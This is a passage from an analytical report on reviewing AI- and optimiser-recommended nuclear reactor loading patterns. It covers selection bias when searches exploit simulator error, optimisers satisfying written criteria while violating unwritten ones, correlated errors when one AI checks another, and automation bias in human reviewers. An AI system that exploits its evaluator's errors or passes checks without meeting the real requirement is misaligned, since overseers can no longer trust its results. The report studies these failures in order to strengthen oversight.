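|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.7% | 5.4% |

Both arrangements exist in practice. Radaideh, Wolverton and colleagues report in *Physics-based Reinforcement Learning Optimisation of Nuclear Assembly Design* that ROSA, a reload optimiser some utilities use, searches with surrogates, and that engineers then adjust the best design by hand with licensed codes. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Optimization* (2023) also treats hand-optimisation after a surrogate search as a known necessity. Both describe Case A. Radaideh and colleagues ran their own search directly on CASMO-4, and the reload studies by Kim and colleagues and by Seurin and Shirvan scored candidates with a core simulator, as in Case B. Searching with the better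 code removes the surrogate's error, but rerunning that code is then no longer a test.

Case A can also contain a smaller version of Case B, because the surrogate inherits the simulator's errors. Suppose that the 2 per cent spread in the simulator's values combines real differences of 1.6 per cent with simulator errors of 1.2 per cent. The simulator's errors then make the winner look, on average, another 2.5 per cent better than it is, and rerunning the simulator won't reveal this. The same thing happens if the applicant's first choice fails and the applicant works down the list until a pattern passes, because the applicant is then selecting on the simulator's result.

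### Shared errors, and evidence from real searches

The formula overstates the problem if the candidates share much of their error. When the simulator underestimates every peak by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives an equivalent formula in which only the part of the error that differs between candidates contributes to the winner's overstatement. If half the error variance in Case B is common to all the patterns, s² falls from 4 to 2 and the optimism from 5.4 to 3.1 per cent. The expected true factor is then 1.63, which is below the limit, but the real value still has about a one in four chance of exceeding it. The common error remains, but an ordinary allowance can cover it because the search did not select for it.

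Hu and Tang tested their formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small set of questions. They measured how much of the winner's advantage over its rivals survived on questions not used in the selection. The surviving fraction differed from the formula's prediction by 0.06 on average. With only 16 questions in the selection set, between 1 and 51 per cent of the advantage survived, depending on the setting. The test is relevant to reactor design, even though it involved language models, because the formula contains no physics.

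A code's errors are probably similar within groups of loading patterns. For example, it might underestimate the peak in most patterns that put fresh assemblies side by side. This grouping leaves the search with fewer independent errors to choose from, which reduces the optimism. But a genetic algorithm doesn't sample at random. When it finds a group with low calculated peaks, it generates more patterns like them, so if the code underestimates the peaks in that group, the search will move towards the error.

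*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power-electronics modules, found that optimisers exploited surrogate error at the edges of the design space. Two rounds of adding training data where the optimisers went removed most of the error at the best compromise designs. But the conventional finite-element model that supplied those data had errors of its own. At some designs, altering the mesh, the grid of small cells on which the program solves its equations, changed the calculated stress in the ceramic by anything from −15.9 to +15.1 per cent. Case B requires this kind of error, which varies widely from one design to another.

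*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compares the aerodynamic surrogate NeuralFoil with the physics code XFOIL. NeuralFoil's mean error in drag was as low as 0.37 per cent, but for the best design in a search for a high lift-to-drag ratio, its value for that ratio differed from XFOIL's by about 9 per cent. Not all of the difference comes from selecting the best design, since dividing lift by drag amplifies small errors. When the wing section had to perform well at several flight conditions, the error at the best designs was at most 2.67 per cent, perhaps because an error at one condition no longer helped a design much.

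Many fuel searches maximise cycle length and only require the peak to stay below a limit. Such searches favour patterns with underestimated peaks, because those patterns are more likely to meet the limit. The formula doesn't give the size of this effect, but a winning pattern whose values are just inside several limits, as in Ivanov and colleagues, deserves the same suspicion.

Case B also answers Golchert. Because s equals t, half of the winner's distance from the mean is error, so the best estimate of its true factor is about 1.75, halfway between the calculated 1.58 and the average candidate's factor. An engineer might instead adapt last cycle's pattern, working within a family whose true factors average 1.60, with the same spread and the same code errors. If the simulator gives 1.58 for her pattern, the best estimate is 1.59. The reviewer sees the same number from the same approved code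 in both submissions, but the optimiser's design should worry him much more. To tell them apart, he needs to know which program scored the candidates, how many there were and how their scores were distributed, but he doesn't need the optimiser itself.

### Replies to the selection effect

The most practical response is to check the design with an independent code that was not used in the search. If its errors are unrelated to the simulator's, it should on average give the winner's true factor of 1.67, which would expose the problem. If the two codes' errors are similar in size and have a correlation of c, the second code reveals only a fraction 1 − c of the optimism. In the earlier example, PARCS gave 1.60 for the submitted pattern. In Case B, a correlation of 0.77 would produce about that result, so two codes that seem to agree well could leave three-quarters of the optimism hidden. The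 second code also stops being a useful check if the applicant keeps adjusting the pattern until it passes in both codes.

Ma and Zhao (2026) make this separation a rule in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* A model's predictions may guide a search without restriction, but any certified conclusion must rest on true evaluations. They also prove that testing a model on random designs is a poor way to find the errors that selection will pick out. Suppose the model badly underestimates one design in 10,000. A test of 300 random designs will miss the fault 97 per cent of the time, but a search over 10,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such design, and in the worst case the search will choose one.

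Their remedy is to repeat the whole search and verify only the winners. They tested this on machine-learning design problems for which they already knew every true answer. Given enough measurements, the audit results had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the performance of actual searches. For R², the usual measure of a model's accuracy, the correlation with performance fell as low as 0.33. An applicant could do such an audit in Case A. If it repeated the search 59 times independently, and the simulator confirmed all 59 winners, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of winners would pass. In Case B, each true evaluation requires a measured core, and loading 59 cores to test a search algorithm would be impractical.

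Measurement is nevertheless the strongest evidence, because a real core does not share the simulator's errors. *RoboBuilder* (2026) gives an extreme example from robotics. Of 22 initial designs for small robots made of snap-fit parts, 15 passed in a simulator that used public data about the parts. The researchers built those 15, and none crossed the real obstacle course in 44 attempts. Selection explains only part of this failure, because the simulator was also badly wrong about some basics. For instance, it assumed that a friction pin would hold 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the measured value was 4.5. After the researchers refitted the simulator to measurements and video, it correctly predicted 35 of 38 recorded runs. Yet only 66 per cent of the later designs that passed in the improved simulator crossed the real course. The two figures measure different things, but the 66 per cent is closer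 to what a reviewer wants to know.

For a reactor, the measurements come only after the operator has bought and loaded the fuel. If the measured power distribution is worse than predicted, the operator can reduce power or change the pattern, at considerable expense. After enough cycles, the applicant could base its allowance on measurements from cores the optimiser had chosen, and the average underestimate in those cores would include the selection effect.

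The formula also shows how much extra margin would be enough. In Case B, the winners' errors would average 5.4 per cent, with a spread of about 1.5 per cent. With 30 measured winners, the multiplier of 2.22 adds 3.3 per cent, so the allowance becomes 8.7 per cent and the highest calculated factor that can pass drops from 1.586 to 1.518. An applicant without such measurements has to estimate s and t, and would probably have to give up some of the fuel savings it bought the optimiser to achieve. Other corrections could, in theory, sacrifice less of those savings. Smith and Winkler proposed adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull the winner's value back towards the average, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives a correction by treating the bias as related to overfitting. Both need a believable model of the errors, which an applicant is least likely to have for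 an unusual core.

Human designers also optimise against codes. They adjust a pattern, rerun the simulator and keep what works, and nobody asks them for a selection correction. Engineers set the usual allowance using operating cores designed this way, so it already includes some selection. Software differs from human designers only in degree, but the difference can be large. In the conditions of Case B, a person who tries ten patterns gains 2.2 per cent of false optimism, which a 4 per cent allowance will usually absorb. If the ten are variations on last year's core, they will share most of their error and the optimism will be smaller still. A regulator can therefore consistently accept the ordinary allowance for hand-drawn patterns and ask for more when software has compared 10,000.

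### When the criteria leave something out

An accurate calculation establishes only that a design meets the criteria somebody wrote down. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, takes up an argument about software that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made in 1997. They distinguished a requirement, which describes what people want to be true in the world, from a specification, which describes something people can build and check. A design that meets the specification satisfies the requirement only given certain facts about how the world behaves, known as domain knowledge.

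For the loading pattern, the specification is that the peak-power factor, with its allowance, stays below 1.65. The requirement is that the fuel stays intact in normal operation and in the accidents the plant must withstand. Connecting the two takes considerable knowledge of cladding, coolant and how accidents unfold, and engineers gained much of it from cores that people had designed. The conventional check tests whether the pattern meets the specification and assumes, based on that knowledge, that a pattern that does so also meets the requirement.

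An example is the deposit of corrosion products that can build up on the hottest fuel rods. Boron from the coolant collects in the deposit, absorbs neutrons and shifts power to other parts of the core. Operators learned about this problem from running reactors. A fuel loading pattern could meet a limit on peak power and still make the problem worse. Once they knew about the problem, engineers could write a criterion for it, but an optimiser run before then would have had no such criterion to meet.

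In the clearest published case, Fazliani and colleagues used several optimisers to reduce the drag of a passenger car, as predicted by a surrogate model. All of them produced cars with very low predicted drag and visibly drooping rears. Nobody had written a constraint on rear ground clearance, because no human designer would have needed one. The surrogate was probably also wrong about such odd shapes, but the cars would have been undrivable even if the drag calculation had been perfect.

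The benchmark's diagnostic report recommended adding the missing criterion, but that helps only when somebody notices the fault. A fault in a map of 157 fuel assemblies is harder to see than a drooping car. Engineers can do better by building their unwritten habits into the search from the start. Radaideh and colleagues turned fuel designers' tactics into rules for their reinforcement-learning system, which found four to five times as many acceptable patterns as older search methods. They wanted a faster search, but the same approach could also keep the search near designs that experts understand.

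People still have to decide whether the list of criteria is complete. In Tan's study, an AI-generated computer model of a wing spar passed all 23 written geometry checks at the first attempt, although some of the later stress criteria remained unresolved. Tan points out that when an organisation approves a set of checks, it records a decision but doesn't prove that the checks capture the requirement. A traditional design review can therefore do something a second calculation can't, because an experienced engineer can look at the design without the list and ask what is odd about it.

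### Designs outside the validated range

A comparison with measurements supports a code only for designs similar to those measured, and a search for better designs tends to produce different ones. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this can happen when the search is unrestricted. It tested five conventional optimisers and three AI agents on aircraft wing design, using a surrogate that took about a second per wing and a fluid-dynamics calculation that averaged about 30 processor-core hours. Of 6,629 requests for the full calculation, 4,009 returned no score. In about two-thirds of these failures, the program rejected the shape or could not build a usable mesh around it.

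One method ran the full calculation on the 32 wings that the surrogate ranked highest. It did this in ten separate runs on the low-load version of the task, and no wing produced a valid result. Models trained to predict such failures didn't help much. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.65 to 0.71 on familiar designs and 0.41 to 0.75 on the optimisers' proposals. A failure means that this calculation could not assess the wing, so it doesn't prove that the wing would be bad.

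A core simulator will probably return a peak-power factor for almost any arrangement of assemblies, including ones unlike any core that has ever run. The number looks the same inside and outside the validated range, so the engineer doesn't get the warning that a stopped calculation would give.

The best response is to confine the search to the range beforehand. The wing study suggests that this need not reduce performance much. When Yang and colleagues used the results of the full calculations to steer the same optimiser towards new designs, it produced a valid wing in all ten runs at the middle load, compared with four out of ten without steering. The average lift-to-drag ratio of the valid wings was 33.0 with steering and 33.2 without. At low load, the steered optimiser succeeded in only six runs out of ten.

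For fuel, the applicant could restrict enrichment, absorber content and burnup, separately and in combination, along with the arrangement of neighbouring assemblies, to what the validation cases cover. The search then can't find a really new kind of core unless the applicant extends the range with new measurements. Restricting the range doesn't remove the selection effect, because the code still has errors within the range, although they are smaller and better known.

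### Whether the search considered safer designs

A pattern that passes the check may be far from the best available. Radaideh and colleagues identified the best pattern for a small fuel assembly by calculating all of the roughly two million possibilities. Their larger assembly had about 10³¹ possible patterns, so they could only compare the ones that different searches had found. They also warn that a search is very likely to find hundreds of patterns with exactly the same score.

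Kim and colleagues' score gave no credit for staying well inside a limit, so it did not favor the safer of two acceptable patterns. The conventional check can't correct for this because it examines only the pattern the software selected. This limitation matters more to a British inspector than to an NRC reviewer.

The applicant can answer the inspector by running another search. It fixes the cycle length at the value it wants, has the software minimise the peak, and reports how much more fuel the safer pattern would need. If hundreds of patterns cost the same, some of the extra safety may be free. An independent code still needs to check the new pattern, because choosing the lowest peak among hundreds of ties is another round of selection.

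### Where conventional analysis is slow or missing

Companies can gain the most from machine learning where the conventional calculation is slow. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* traces the idea of replacing the core simulator with a neural network when planning boiling-water reactor reloads to work published in 2003. Simulators were then too slow for a large search. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* cites a search using neural networks that took 0.7 per cent of the computing time of a search using a physics code.

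The VERA-CS timings showed that slowness alone is a weak objection to a conventional check, because the applicant has to check only the designs it might submit. Slowness becomes a serious obstacle when one design requires thousands of calculations, for example to cover every accident at every stage of a cycle, and the applicant is tempted to use the surrogate to choose which calculations to skip.

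A missing analysis is harder to deal with. Fazliani and colleagues could not run a physics calculation on their drooping cars because the surrogate's developers had trained it on 12,000 simulations made under a restricted software licence, and distributed the results but not the means to run more. In other fields, the only conventional check is an experiment. Ma and Zhao describe a report that an autonomous laboratory had made dozens of new compounds, guided by machine-learning predictions of which crystals would be stable. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known.

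If no accepted calculation exists, the applicant has to test the design or make a weaker safety claim for it. For instance, a fuel supplier with a new spacer grid shape would have to measure critical heat flux on a heated bundle of rods, whatever its model predicted. Such tests are expensive, but the applicant needs them only for the design it has chosen, and the optimiser may have saved it from building many worse ones.

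### A second AI as the check

An applicant might propose to have another AI system check the work of the first. Two checks are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose that each misses a certain kind of mistake 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 1 per cent of the time. If the failures have a correlation of c, the probability that both miss it is

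0.1² + c × 0.1 × 0.9

which is 6.4 per cent for a correlation of 0.6. The second check would then remove about a third of the missed mistakes, where an independent one would remove nine-tenths.

Tan cites two 2025 studies suggesting that language models' errors are substantially correlated. Elliot Kim and colleagues found this across more than 350 models, and the correlation was high among the larger and more accurate models even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. An applicant that switches to a better checking model may therefore get fewer errors in total, but more of the remaining errors will be ones that the designing model also makes.

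These studies concern language models, and surrogates may do better or worse. Two surrogates trained on the same core simulator share its errors. If one were trained on SIMULATE-3 output and the other on measurements, their agreement would be stronger evidence, but most of that evidence would come from the measurements.

A second AI can still be useful for finding problems. A language model wrote the diagnostic report on the drooping cars, using pictures of the designs and the results of a set of fixed checks. An engineer can check such an objection by looking at the car or running a calculation, so a false alarm wastes some time and a correct one may prevent an accident. When the second AI finds nothing wrong, the engineer has no objection to check. Tan advises treating agreement between models as a signal and measuring how often models that agree are correct on the task in question. For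 a loading pattern, someone would have to plant known errors in a set of submissions and count how many both systems missed.

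## How a recommendation influences the person reviewing it

A review depends on people noticing problems, and people who have already seen a computer's answer tend to check less carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to assume nothing is wrong when the software reports no problem, instead of checking independently. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, often despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the software didn't report it.

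Suppose the reviewer of the loading pattern uses an AI tool that compares submissions with the requirements. The tool wrongly reports that the 4 per cent uncertainty allowance is adequate for this core. The reviewer's own PARCS result of 1.60 suggests otherwise, but he assumes that PARCS is at fault and accepts the allowance, which is an error of commission. The tool does not flag the reused assemblies, so he never asks what happens if the previous cycle ends 20 days early. The pattern would fail its limit in that case, so not asking is an error of omission.

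A recommended design can have a similar effect even when the reviewer uses no review tool. When an applicant calls a pattern the best of 10,000, the reviewer has reason to think somebody has already examined it closely, but the applicant's engineers may have accepted the top result just as readily.

### Experiments on automated advice

Much of the controlled evidence comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases unaided and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased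 the model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image meant to explain each prediction. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
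| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, and the clinicians still did much worse than they had unaided. So an explanation can accurately reflect the model and still fail to warn the person reading it. The explanations may have helped a little, but the estimated benefit of 2.3 points had an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so we can't conclude from the study that they did.

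If these effects held for any mixture of cases, the AI without explanations would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five predictions were biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). That might be acceptable to a hospital, but an average is less reassuring to a regulator, which has to be able to defend each finding separately.

Researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a person starts with the right answer and changes it after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, explains that this measure separates automation bias from other mistakes. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports a rate of 6 to 11 per cent across controlled clinical studies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, reports rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent for its two samples.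 The paper acknowledges that it measures only errors of commission.

To measure omission, an experimenter has to know what people would have noticed without the automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although they knew their gauges were always right.

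These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Telling a reviewer that an AI tool makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough. Over the whole task, the students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it, so taking it away would have lowered their scores.

Professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. According to Stein, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert shut one down in the simulator. When they explained their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" warning signs that had not been there. Notes a reviewer makes during the work may therefore be better evidence of what he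 checked than an account he writes at the end.

Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. However, both members of a pair watched the same screen, and the "co-pilot" also had to do multiplication problems. Two NRC engineers who examine a submission separately should be a better safeguard, but if both begin with the same AI summary, their situation is more like that of the student pairs.

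Skitka also tested why people follow bad advice. In one written scenario, 61 students played the supervisor of a nuclear plant whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. The students learned how reliable each source was and saw both on equal terms. They averaged 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), though individual scores were spread along the whole scale. This suggests that people in the flying task mostly failed to look at the other evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it.

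### Engineers judging AI-proposed designs

Studies of engineers are fewer and mostly concern designers. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) describes people laying out gear trains with a model that suggested where to place each part. One participant who knew little about gears decided to trust the AI and take its top pick, and so did an experienced gear-train designer. When the model rated all the options equally, the experienced designer became indecisive and frustrated, and did not try to use his own intuition. This observation concerns one man, but expertise like his is supposed to protect against relying on the model in this way.

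In *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, participants tried to design a truss that was strong for its weight, and could accept or reject an AI's suggestions. Their confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. Reviewers rarely see how well a recommendation performed. If a code underestimates a core's peak by 3 per cent, the core may run for years without damaging any fuel. The reviewer will not learn of the error unless somebody compares the start-up measurements with the prediction and sends him the result.

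How an applicant presents a design may also influence the reviewer. In the two experiments in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), engineers chose from lists of AI-generated designs shown in different forms, including pictures and performance figures. The form affected which designs they chose and how well they could pick the best one. A reviewer given four peaking values, all below their limits, might accept a pattern that would bother her if she saw it on a core map.

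In these studies people choose among designs, whereas a reviewer usually judges one design against fixed limits. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which regulators' engineers review AI-proposed designs, some of them faulty. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) cites research in which AI recommendations helped low performers and could hinder high performers, which would be a problem for an agency that relies on its experts.

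The medical results apply only partly to regulatory reviewers. Like reviewers, the clinicians were experts doing a familiar kind of task, but they worked from short case descriptions and no patient depended on their answers. A reviewer can question the applicant, run another code and take weeks to decide. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such differences matter. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake. It is therefore reasonable to expect a wrong AI output to make a reviewer's judgement worse on average, but there is no basis for expecting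 a fall of 11.3 points.

Scientific peer review is closer to a regulator's work because experts do it slowly and in writing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that reviewers may defer to AI suggestions and that their opinions may converge. It calls for user studies to find out whether reviewers catch the AI's errors or pass them on, which is still an open question.

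### Slow, document-heavy review

In July 2026, Stein presented an analysis of AI that helps the reviewer, for instance by summarising a submission or checking it against requirements. He works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power, and he wants regulators to use AI. He acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited because regulators have only begun to use such tools. He therefore bases his predictions on research in other fields.

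He finds that slow review protects against automation bias in several ways. Reviewers have time to think, although he warns that this helps only if they use it to reason independently. A submission passes through several layers of review, and each can catch what the previous one missed. Reviewers also have to write down their reasons, which makes them engage with the evidence and lets others challenge it. That protection disappears if the reasons merely repeat the AI's output.

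Months of working with a reliable tool can change how people review. Stein expects reviewers to get used to the tool being right and eventually treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. When technical submissions are long, reviewers have a strong incentive to rely on the tool instead of reading them. Engineers who no longer do routine checks by hand gradually lose the skill to tell when the tool has failed. Responsibility also becomes less clear, because each person in the chain can assume that someone else has checked the output.

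The use of the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war illustrates how an organisation can influence whether people check automated recommendations. Patriot crews relied on the system's automated classifications and fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A later analysis put much of the blame on training and organisational culture, which had not emphasised independent checks. The crews had only seconds to decide, so the case is limited evidence about slow review, but an agency can also discourage checking over years.

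An invented example shows why habituation would be hard to notice. Suppose that a reviewer working alone finds 80 per cent of the problems in a submission. An AI tool finds 95 per cent of those in familiar designs but only 50 per cent in unusual ones. After two years with the tool, the reviewer finds only 20 per cent of the problems it misses. If the chance of his finding a problem doesn't depend on whether the tool can find it, the percentage that nobody catches is:

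| | Familiar design | Unusual design |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 20% | 20% |
| Tool and a vigilant reviewer | 1% | 10% |
| Tool and a habituated reviewer | 4% | 40% |

The habituated reviewer does far better on familiar designs with the tool than he did without it, so he has no reason to change his habits. However, he now misses twice as much as before on unusual designs. If one submission in twenty is unusual, his overall miss rate is 5.8 per cent, and the agency's statistics would show a large improvement. Those statistics would be a poor guide to his performance on unusual designs, which optimisers tend to produce.

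The NRC already has detailed guidance on how people and automation should share work, but it applies that guidance to plant control rooms. Stein proposes that the agency take the same approach to its own reviews, by deciding which tasks people must continue to do and showing that they can still do them when the AI fails.

### Deadlines, AI-drafted applications and the regulator's own AI

Reviewers also have less time. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions, of at most 18 months for a new reactor and a year for the continued operation of an existing one. It also called for deadlines on licence amendments, which an applicant may need for a new fuel. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is inconclusive. Even if time pressure has no such effect, a deadline leaves less time for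 another round of questions or a PARCS run.

AI may let applicants produce text much faster. In April 2026 the American Nuclear Society reported that the Department of Energy had completed a proof-of-concept trial in which Everstar's AI tool generated chapter 5 of an NRC licence application. Generating a chapter doesn't show that its contents are correct. If applicants can draft chapters quickly, they may submit more material for NRC staff to read.

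The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists uses of generative AI that are under way or in development. They include fuel management and reviews of power increases, licence renewals and advanced reactors that repeat an earlier design. The plan also lists writing first drafts of documents, though it does not mention drafts of safety findings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their opinions shifted towards its suggestions. A reviewer who starts from an AI's draft might similarly come to agree with it.

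The NRC says it will measure success under seven headings, including productivity, adoption of AI and public confidence. None is about whether reviewers still catch errors, although the agency could add such a measure under the governance heading.

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that governments and companies are using AI's demand for electricity to justify weaker nuclear regulation. It also objects to using generative AI to speed up licensing, because a safety case comes from a process of analysis and challenge, which producing documents faster does not replace.

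Supporters of AI-assisted licensing argue that much of the work is routine. The NRC expects automated document review to free its staff for more valuable oversight and research. Stein lists consistency, speed, coverage of large sets of documents and easier access to past decisions as advantages. A tool that finds two different burnup values for the same assembly, 900 pages apart, would help any reviewer. Faster review could also benefit safety when the change awaiting approval would improve a plant.

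These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of using AI depends largely on the task. An AI that finds inconsistent values saves labour without replacing anyone's judgement. If it writes the explanation of why a core is safe, however, engineers may miss gaps in their reasoning that they often discover by writing the explanation themselves. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that automation can make safety documents more consistent while fewer people understand the system they describe. Reviewers may then mistake fluent text for understanding. They also lose the confused paragraphs by human authors that often show where the analysis is weak.

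### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

For the conclusions that matter most to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. This directly addresses the recommendation's influence on the reviewer, and *ReviseMate* (2025) describes the approach as promising. By contrast, it says that explaining a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it without substantially reducing over-reliance. Evidence from regulatory review is still lacking.

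The reviewer of a loading pattern has to see the recommended design in order to review it. But before looking at the applicant's 1.58, he can run PARCS and write down how large a difference would worry him. If he uses an AI checking tool, he can list his own concerns before opening its report. For less important points, a measure suggested by Skitka's scenario takes less effort: putting the independent evidence beside the AI's answer so that nobody has to look for it.

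Developers can also have the AI withhold an answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives, or missed diagnoses. A review tool with this feature might reduce errors of commission but leave more problems undetected, so it should at least show clearly where it has given no answer.

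An agency can test whether reviewers are still checking the AI's output by having known errors planted in it and counting how many they find. The agency then removes the errors before anyone relies on the material. Stein suggests watching for a decline in the number found. He also reports that aviation training with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias without eliminating it, which offers some indirect support for the method.

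A few planted errors prove little about a reviewer, however, just as a few clean tests prove little about a surrogate. A reviewer who finds all five planted errors could still have a true detection rate of only about 55 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 90 per cent, the agency would need 29 planted errors with none missed, so it would probably have to pool results from many reviewers. Some of the errors should be missing items, such as an accident that the analysis leaves out, because changed numbers mainly test for errors of commission.

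Training by explanation alone has a limited effect. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students who learned about both kinds of error made 2.59 errors of commission out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

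Stein also recommends that staff regularly do some reviews without AI to preserve their skills. The reasoning seems sound, since people who never review a core by hand will struggle to judge a tool's review of one. Participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab exercise also worried about skill loss. But nobody has shown how often reviewers need the practice, or that it makes them more vigilant when they use the tool again. It also takes experienced staff, whom the agency is already short of, away from applications with deadlines.

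The evidence on personal accountability is mixed. Stein recommends that a named person be responsible for each AI-generated finding they approve. He cites a 2000 experiment in which, by his account, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while following procedures did not give the same protection. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on their pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this appeared only in a later analysis of the data. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Requiring a signature also imposes accountability from outside, so it may do little by itself.

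Bloomfield proposes a more demanding method, the Personal Understanding Statement, in which each person involved in a decision sets out what they understand in a form that others can challenge. People often believe they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer of the loading pattern might have to explain why the hottest rod is where it is, which assumption would do the most damage if wrong, and what result would change their mind. The method is new, and Bloomfield offers only initial ideas for testing it. A colleague should probably ask the questions in person, because a language model could write a convincing statement for someone who understood very little.

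## Methods for organising the review and combining the evidence

A reviewer of the loading pattern may have a file on the surrogate, several physics calculations and a list of his own doubts, and must combine them into one judgement. Most methods for doing this come from aviation or from work on safety-critical software, and few people have tried them on a design that software recommended.

### A separate rule for each unit of work

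Tan thinks it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system is trustworthy in general, because the same system may suit one part of a job and not another. Engineers using Tan's October 2026 framework split a job into units, each small enough for a single rule to cover, and give each unit one of six arrangements. The right-hand column below gives examples for a reload.

| Arrangement | Who or what accepts the result | Possible use in a reload |
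|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checking | A fixed program accepts the AI's product only if it passes every written check | Writing the core simulator's input file |
| Statistically calibrated acceptance | A scoring rule, set using a sample with known answers | Summarising hundreds of fuel inspection records |
| Human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person produces the result and labels the AI's material as advice | Deciding whether the validation cases resemble the pattern |
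| Human adjudication of an AI product | An authorised person accepts, revises or rejects the AI's draft | Drafting the reload report |
| Established tool | An existing program with validation evidence does the work | Calculating peak power |
| No AI | People do the work and record that no AI contributed | Approving the submission |

To choose an arrangement, the engineers first ask whether an established tool already does the job well enough that AI would add nothing worthwhile. If not, they ask whether AI could help and whether its product may become the final result. After answering these questions, they choose how to accept that product. They may choose deterministic checking only if the checking program already exists and they have evidence that it works. If somebody could write one but hasn't, a person has to adjudicate in the meantime.

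For each unit, the engineers record the requirement, the written checks that stand for it, the arrangement, the fallback and every condition the arrangement depends on. They also record what supports each condition, which may be a proof, data, a decision by someone with authority, or engineering evidence such as tests and reviews. A unit is ready when every condition has adequate support. Until then, people keep doing that work without AI. If a unit is ready but the AI's output fails its check, the engineers use the fallback, which might be another attempt or an engineer doing the work by hand.

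Statistical acceptance is the hardest arrangement to use for a design. It needs a recurring kind of task, a fixed version of the AI and many examples with known answers. Tan doesn't allow it for one-off decisions.

For recurring work, Tan also derives a condition for the AI route to do better than the process it replaces. Let a be the fraction of AI products that the check accepts, and m the old process's error rate on those same cases. Among the accepted products, let e be the fraction that break the written checks, and g the fraction that pass them but fail the real requirement. The increase in the proportion of correct results is then at least

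a × (m − e − g)

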